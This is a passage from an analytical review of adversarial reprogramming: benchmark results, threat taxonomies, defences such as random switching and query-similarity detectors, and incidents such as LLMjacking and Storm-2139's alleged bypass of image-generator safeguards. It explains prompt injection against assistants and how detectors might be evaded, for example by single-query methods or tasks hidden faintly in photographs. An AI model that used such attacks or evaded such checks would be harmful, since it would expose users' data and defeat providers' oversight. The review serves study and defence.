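| RVP | One frame and an output mapping | 82.7% | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| TaskRes | Corrections to the classifier | 81.7% | 82.7% | 81.6% |
| Tip-Adapter-F | A store of image features | 81.5% | 85.9% | 81.0% |
| LP++ | A classifier built from images and text | 81.2% | 85.5% | 80.8% |
| CoOp | A learned text prompt | 81.1% | 85.0% | 80.7% |
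| Decoupled prompts | Several frames and an output mapping | 80.1% | 93.9% | 78.7% |

RVP has the best average, but nearly all of its lead over TaskRes comes from EuroSAT. On food, scenes and textures, RVP trails the best alternative by about 2 to 3 points. The comparison also leaves out full fine-tuning, which did much better than pixel prompts in the tests by Zhang, Li and colleagues.

When Li, Cai and colleagues removed the trained frame, average accuracy fell by 4.7 points, and EuroSAT accounted for two-thirds of the loss. Removing the trained frames from the decoupled method had lowered accuracy by 13.1 points. The trained pattern seems to add less when a method makes better use of the model's outputs.

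*You Only Reprogram Once* takes this furthest. Its method, YORO, trains no pattern at all. It runs each training image through the frozen model once and records the complete list of output scores, z. It then calculates the average list μ_c for each class c, and a matrix Σ that describes how scores vary within classes. A new image goes to the class with the highest value of

zᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ_c − ½ μ_cᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ_c + log π_c,

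where π_c is the share of training images in class c. This is linear discriminant analysis, a statistical method from the 1930s, with an adjustment that steadies the estimate of Σ. On the version of CLIP in the table above, YORO averaged 81.2%, and adding 20 rounds of frame training raised this only to 81.4%. On a flower dataset with a smaller CLIP model, it reached 94.0% after 17 seconds of training. Decoupled prompts took about an hour and reached 80.9%.

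On ordinary classifiers, YORO's advantage depends on the network receiving large enough pictures. With ResNet-18, YORO averaged 68.6%, above the 46.7% of the refined Bayesian mapping, but the older methods had used pictures at their original, often tiny, size. With the older layout, YORO scored 54.7%, below the 56.3% for a frame and table trained together. When every method received full-size pictures, YORO scored 69.1% and that approach scored 60.8%.

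Training a pattern still helps with house numbers and traffic signs, which differ most from the photographs these networks learned from. For house numbers, it raised YORO's accuracy by 4.7 to 24.1 points, depending on the set-up. The 2018 tasks of classifying digits and counting squares were similarly unlike those photographs. For many other tasks, the methods now resemble older forms of transfer learning. A classifier's raw scores are weighted sums of the signals in its last hidden layer, so YORO's rule amounts to a linear probe that the user can build without seeing those signals.

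### One capacity or three?

In a 2025 survey, Ye and colleagues describe what the attack revealed more broadly as "reprogrammability", a fixed network's capacity to take on tasks outside its original training through changes to its inputs and outputs. Their coauthors include Pin-Yu Chen, who also worked on the 2020 experiments on commercial services. They group three techniques under this term. Model reprogramming usually learns a change to the raw input, prompt tuning learns numbers that go into the model's internal layers, and what they call prompt instruction uses a written request or worked examples. All three fit the 2018 scheme of an input map, an unchanged model and an output map.

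The grouping is useful because it shows that separate research communities had been working on related problems, as the history of visual prompting confirms. All three techniques let one copy of a model serve many tasks. But the grouping is so general that it covers nearly any use of a fixed model, and it leaves out differences that matter in practice.

A learned frame needs labelled examples and either gradients or many queries, while a request in English may need no examples. A learned prompt also rarely works on a different model, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge, whereas a user can give the same English request to several. The largest difference is what the developer intended. Developers train chatbots to follow instructions, so a user who asks one to sort reviews by sentiment is using it as designed, whereas nobody trained an ImageNet classifier to count squares. Counting both as reprogramming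 stretches the survey's phrase about tasks "outside" the original training and leaves out much of what made the 2018 result surprising.

The difference also affects oversight, because a provider can read a written request, and often the answer, and decide whether to allow it, but can't judge a coloured frame and a private label mapping in the same way.

Ye and colleagues also overstate the evidence linking reprogrammability to model size. They cite a power law relating size to the gap between prompting and fine-tuning, and attribute it to Bahng and colleagues, who did not fit one and found that larger vision-only models did not necessarily respond better to prompts.

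### Permission

The mathematics of a frame is the same whether or not its use is hostile. Cai and colleagues treat visual reprogramming and adversarial reprogramming as two names for the same method, and their tables include the attack as a baseline for comparing accuracy. A use is adversarial when the model's owner has not agreed to it. By this test, the 2018 experiments were not attacks, because they used networks whose makers had published the weights. Tsai and colleagues' experiment on Clarifai is harder to classify. They paid for their queries, so whether it was an attack depends on what the company allowed its customers to do.

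Whether someone has permission to adapt a model is separate from whether the adaptation does harm. Bahng and colleagues imagine a pedestrian wearing a pattern that makes them easier for cars to see. The pattern could save a life, even though the pedestrian has no access to the car's vision system and might never ask its owner for permission. Someone could also adapt an openly available model for a harmful purpose without breaking any condition its maker had set.

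Because the technique is the same, a provider that blocks it also blocks customers who adapt the model with permission. Ye and colleagues recognise this conflict between safeguards and legitimate flexibility. Checking inputs for strange frames may not work for long either. In one of its versions, YORO sends the model an ordinary picture with no pattern on it, so the queries would be hard to identify. It does need the full list of scores, which a provider could withhold by returning only the top label, though that would make the service somewhat less useful to honest users.

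The papers on adaptation vary widely in how much they discuss misuse. The impact statement by Cai and colleagues mentions many potential consequences for society, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". This is stock wording in machine learning papers, so it is weak evidence of what they believe. Ye and colleagues devote a section to ethics and security, covering evasion of safeguards, bias, alignment and legal responsibility. They ask who is liable if one company builds a model, a user reprograms it with a prompt shared by an online community, and the result harms somebody else. They leave the question open and call for legal rules. Their examples of evading safeguards concern language models, and they do not discuss the theft of computing power that Elsayed and colleagues had feared.

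## Did the feared misuse happen?

In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues warned of stolen computing power, automated CAPTCHA solving, hijacked assistants and tasks that break a provider's rules. Criminals have since stolen AI computing power on a large scale, and one network used stolen access to make thousands of forbidden images, according to a lawsuit. The published accounts attribute these cases to stolen credentials and do not mention adversarial programs.

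### Stolen computation

Cloud providers charge customers for using a large language model (LLM) and identify each customer by a secret key or login. In credential theft, a thief steals the key or login and uses the model at the customer's expense. Security companies call this LLMjacking, after cryptojacking, in which intruders mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers. Sysdig, a cloud security company, also applies the term to the use of model servers that their owners have left exposed.

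Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, dealt with several LLMjacking cases in 2026 at companies in finance, retail, technology and transport. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day in some cases and reached $1 million at some organisations before the thieves lost access. These are the worst cases that one company saw, so they don't show how common such theft is. The figures come from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), which also describes underground markets for stolen credentials. Some groups specialise in breaking in, and others run gateways that pool and resell the stolen access.

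Researchers also set up decoy servers to attract attackers. According to Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks*, the decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, or about 972 a day. This figure counts attempts, and a single automated scanner can produce many of them.

Computing theft has therefore happened, but LLMjacking is almost the reverse of the 2018 attack. In adversarial reprogramming, the attacker may be allowed to send queries but makes the model do a job its owner never intended. An LLMjacker has no right to send queries but typically wants the model to do its normal job. The sums also differ in scale. At the $0.001 per image that Clarifai charged in 2020, someone would have to classify 100 million images in a day to run up a $100,000 bill.

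Elsayed and colleagues speculated that attackers might one day reprogram some networks to carry out arbitrary computations. Thieves now have less reason to reprogram them. Google expects criminals to favour LLMjacking over cryptojacking because it pays so well, which suggests that a model's ordinary answers are worth more to them than general-purpose computing.

### CAPTCHAs and spam

Later security papers repeated the 2018 example of a photo service reprogrammed to solve CAPTCHAs but added no real case. Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues at Microsoft and Harvard called the example a "hypothetical scenario" in *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019). Zheng, Feng and colleagues used it to introduce the threat in *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022), then ran their experiments on medical images.

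Spam accounts are not evidence of reprogramming, because spammers were already getting past CAPTCHAs before 2018, for instance by paying people to solve them. Reprogramming may also be unnecessary for the many CAPTCHAs that ask which pictures contain a bus or a traffic light, since a photo service's classifier may already recognise such objects. An attacker would need to reprogram it only for other kinds of puzzle, such as distorted letters.

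### Assistants turned against their users

Prompt injection is the nearest modern equivalent to the hijacked assistant. An attacker puts instructions in an email, web page or other content that an assistant will read, and the assistant follows them as though they came from its user. An assistant that can also search the user's files or send messages may leak private information.

This harm matches the 2018 warning more closely than LLMjacking does, because the attack comes through the model's input. An assistant built on a language model can also act on what it reads, which a reprogrammed classifier cannot do. But the attacker can write the instructions in ordinary language and does not need a learned program.

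Security researchers have demonstrated prompt injection on working commercial assistants, so the danger is real. It is harder to establish how much harm criminals have done with it. Someone whose assistant has leaked an email may never notice, whereas a company whose keys are stolen eventually sees the charges.

### Tasks that break a provider's rules

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a group the company calls Storm-2139. Some members developed tools, others supplied them to users, often for payment, and the users generated forbidden images, including nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities. The group allegedly got into customers' accounts with credentials the customers had exposed publicly, then bypassed the services' safeguards.

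Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024 and named four defendants the following February. In Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the company alleges that the defendants used stolen keys and custom software to make "thousands of harmful images" with its Azure OpenAI Service, which gives paying customers access to OpenAI's models. These are allegations rather than court findings, although the court issued a preliminary injunction that allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group used.

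The complaint lists seven unnamed users of the group's tools. Four allegedly made intimate images of celebrities. The other three allegedly gained access unlawfully but did not appear to make anything that violated the terms of use. The first four are accused of combining two harms from the 2018 list, stealing computing and using it for a purpose the provider forbids.

The image generator was doing the task its makers had trained it for, turning descriptions into pictures. The content of the pictures and the way the users got in broke the rules. Adversarial reprogramming would have made the model perform a different task, as when Tsai, Chen and Ho got a moderation service to sort brain scans.

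A milder kind of unintended use requires no break-in. Many companies instruct a general language model to act as a narrow assistant, for example to answer questions about a bank's products. A customer who gets the assistant to write computer code is using it for a task the bank never intended, at the bank's expense.

The *OffTopicEval* benchmark (2025) measures how well such assistants accept requests within their purpose and refuse the rest, across several languages and subject areas. None of the models tested came close to being reliable. Simple changes to the prompts substantially improved refusals without retraining. The benchmark measures what assistants will accept, so it can't show how often people exploit them. Off-topic requests also have little in common with the 2018 method, since the user just asks for what they want and reads the answer.

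### How security specialists classified the threat

Security specialists noticed adversarial reprogramming within months of the original paper. Li, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Security Matters*, surveyed attacks on machine learning and listed reprogramming among "derived topics", describing it as a mixture of transfer learning and adversarial behaviour.

A year later, Siva Kumar and colleagues included reprogramming as number six in their list of eleven deliberate attacks. They classed it as a threat to both the integrity of a system and its availability to legitimate users. They also recorded whether each attack violates the traditional idea of access or authorization, and judged that reprogramming does not. LLMjacking clearly would by the same test.

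In the same month, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) published guidance for Microsoft's engineers, *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*. They rated the severity of reprogramming as "Important to Critical" but called it "an abuse scenario", which a provider would be more likely to handle by disabling an account than by opening a security incident. They mainly recommended strong authentication, access control and the removal of offending accounts.

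Their example was a facial recognition service whose weak access controls let outsiders build a deepfake generator on top of it. It involves no learned program, and it looks much more like the conduct later alleged against Storm-2139 than like a classifier reprogrammed to count squares. "Reprogramming" had already begun to mean almost any unwelcome use of a model.

*AI Product Security*, a primer for developers by two Ericsson employees (Isaac and Reno, 2023), still named adversarial reprogramming as one of four threats specific to AI. The others were tampering with training data, feeding a model deceptive inputs, and extracting secrets through queries. Isaac and Reno advised developers to protect a model's parameters, update it regularly and watch for unusual behaviour. As evidence that the threat was real, they cited only the 2018 experiments and the later black-box work, and they mentioned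 no incident.

### Defences

In *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) presented what they called the first defence against reprogramming. They divide part of a network into blocks, train several versions of each block, and choose one version of each at random for every input. With two blocks and 30 versions of each, an input can take any of 900 routes. Every route can do the original task, but a single adversarial program has to work on whichever route is chosen.

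Random switching reduced accuracy for honest users only slightly, from 79.2% to 78.7% on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues also tried to reprogram the network to read handwritten digits. The simple 2018 program did poorly on their small network even without a defence, so they gave the attacker a more flexible input map, which reached 95.1% accuracy on the unprotected network. Random switching lowered this considerably, and by more than the other defences they tried.

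The attacker in the test had white-box access. Wang and colleagues also tested ordinary adversarial examples made by attackers who adapt to the randomness, for instance by averaging over several runs, but they reported no such test for reprogramming.

Zheng and colleagues dealt with the more realistic attacker who can only send queries. To estimate gradients, this attacker submits many slightly altered copies of the same images, and their detector looks for these near-copies. A small network G converts each query x into 256 numbers, so that similar pictures should end up close together. The detector then calculates the average distance between the new query and the k most similar earlier ones from the same account:

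d̄ = (1/k) Σ_i ‖G(x) − G(x_i)‖.

If d̄ falls below a threshold, the provider bans the account. Zheng and colleagues set k to 50. They assumed that the attacker opens a new account after each ban and that the detector starts again with an empty history, so it can make at most one detection for every 51 queries. If it makes D detections in Q queries, its score is

σ* = 51 × D / Q.

The table gives some results for AlexNet. "Prepared elsewhere" means the attacker first trained the program on a different network, a ResNet-50, and used queries only to adjust the program.

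| New task | Attack | Accuracy | Queries | Detections | Share of possible detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye disease | Queries only | 79.3% | 134,400 | 2,266 | 86.0% |
| Eye disease | Prepared elsewhere | 80.0% | 14,400 | 208 | 73.7% |
| Skin lesions | Queries only | 79.7% | 51,480 | 980 | 97.1% |
| Skin lesions | Prepared elsewhere | 78.7% | 4,680 | 78 | 85.0% |

Across all of Zheng and colleagues' tests, the detector made 83 to 97% of the possible detections against attackers who relied on queries alone, and 68 to 89% against those who prepared elsewhere. They concluded that it remains effective in the second case. But the percentages understate how much preparation helps, because the burden on an attacker is having to open new accounts. On the eye-disease task, preparation cut banned accounts from 2,266 to 208, with no loss of accuracy. Opening 208 accounts is still probably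 enough of a nuisance to put off someone who has an easier way to get a classifier.

The absolute query counts in the table may be too low. They correspond to one round of gradient estimation for each test image. With the training settings that Zheng and colleagues describe, including ten passes over 3,000 eye images, the attack in the first row would take about 1.7 million queries.

They acknowledged that they had not tested an attacker who knows about the detector and tries to evade it, and that they had given the detector unlimited memory, which no provider has. False alarms may also be a problem. They chose the threshold so that only 0.1% of queries would be falsely flagged if honest customers sent a random stream of ImageNet pictures. Real customers can be much more repetitive, so a factory that photographs the same part all day might look like an attacker.

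Newer techniques could also make the detector obsolete. It depends on near-copies, but some methods from 2026, such as YORO, need to send each training image only once.

Human reviewers would not be a dependable substitute. Elsayed and colleagues showed in 2018 that they could hide a whole task inside an ordinary photograph. They scrambled the pixels of a digit and its program, made the result faint, and added it to the photograph:

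X_adv = clip( X_photo + α · tanh( shuffle(X̃) + W ⊙ shuffle(M) ) ).

Here α is a small number that keeps the change faint, and clip keeps the pixel values within the permitted range. The altered photograph looked much like the original, but accuracy was lower than with a visible program. This version used the same photograph for every digit, so a detector that compares queries might still catch it.

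### Why is there no record of such an attack?

None of the incident accounts, security guides or defence papers records anyone using an adversarial program against a live service outside research, though this doesn't show that it has never happened. The incident accounts describe stolen credentials, and the guides and papers rely on experiments and imagined cases. The possible explanations for the lack of recorded cases rest on reasoning about costs and incentives, with little direct evidence.

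The most convincing explanation is that it was cheaper for attackers to train or adapt their own classifier than to reprogram someone else's. This was already true in 2018, so it can explain the whole period.

The availability of general models that follow plain-language instructions is a good explanation for the lack of known attacks in recent years, especially if assistants set up for one purpose often accept requests for another. But it can't explain the lack of known attacks in the first few years after the warning, because such models were not yet widely available.

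Metered access is at best a partial explanation. It may deter paying customers from reprogramming, but it hasn't prevented theft. Stolen keys are valuable because access costs money and the thief's usage is billed to the key's owner.

Weak reporting is the hardest explanation to rule out. A reprogrammed classifier returns normal labels to what looks like a normal customer, so the provider may never notice. If it does, it may follow Marshall and colleagues' suggestion and close the account without treating the matter as a security incident, which may leave no public record. But Storm-2139 left traces in code repositories, websites and online discussions, and an organised trade in adversarial programs would probably do the same. A few people using a free service for small tasks could more easily go unreported.

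### Were the authors wrong only about the route?

On a more favourable reading, Elsayed and colleagues foresaw the kind of misuse that Microsoft alleges and were wrong only about how it would happen. They treated their image experiments as one instance of a broader idea and described the harms as possibilities that depended on further research.

This is partly right, but the forecast of theft was not very specific. People steal and misuse most kinds of valuable computing, and cryptojacking needs no neural network. The new claim in 2018 was that attackers could do this through a model's inputs, and the method of attack determines which defences work. Detecting near-identical images would not have kept Storm-2139 out of customers' accounts, and protecting keys better would not stop a paying customer from reprogramming a model with a learned frame around an image. The warning about assistants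 has held up better, because attacks on them do come through the input.
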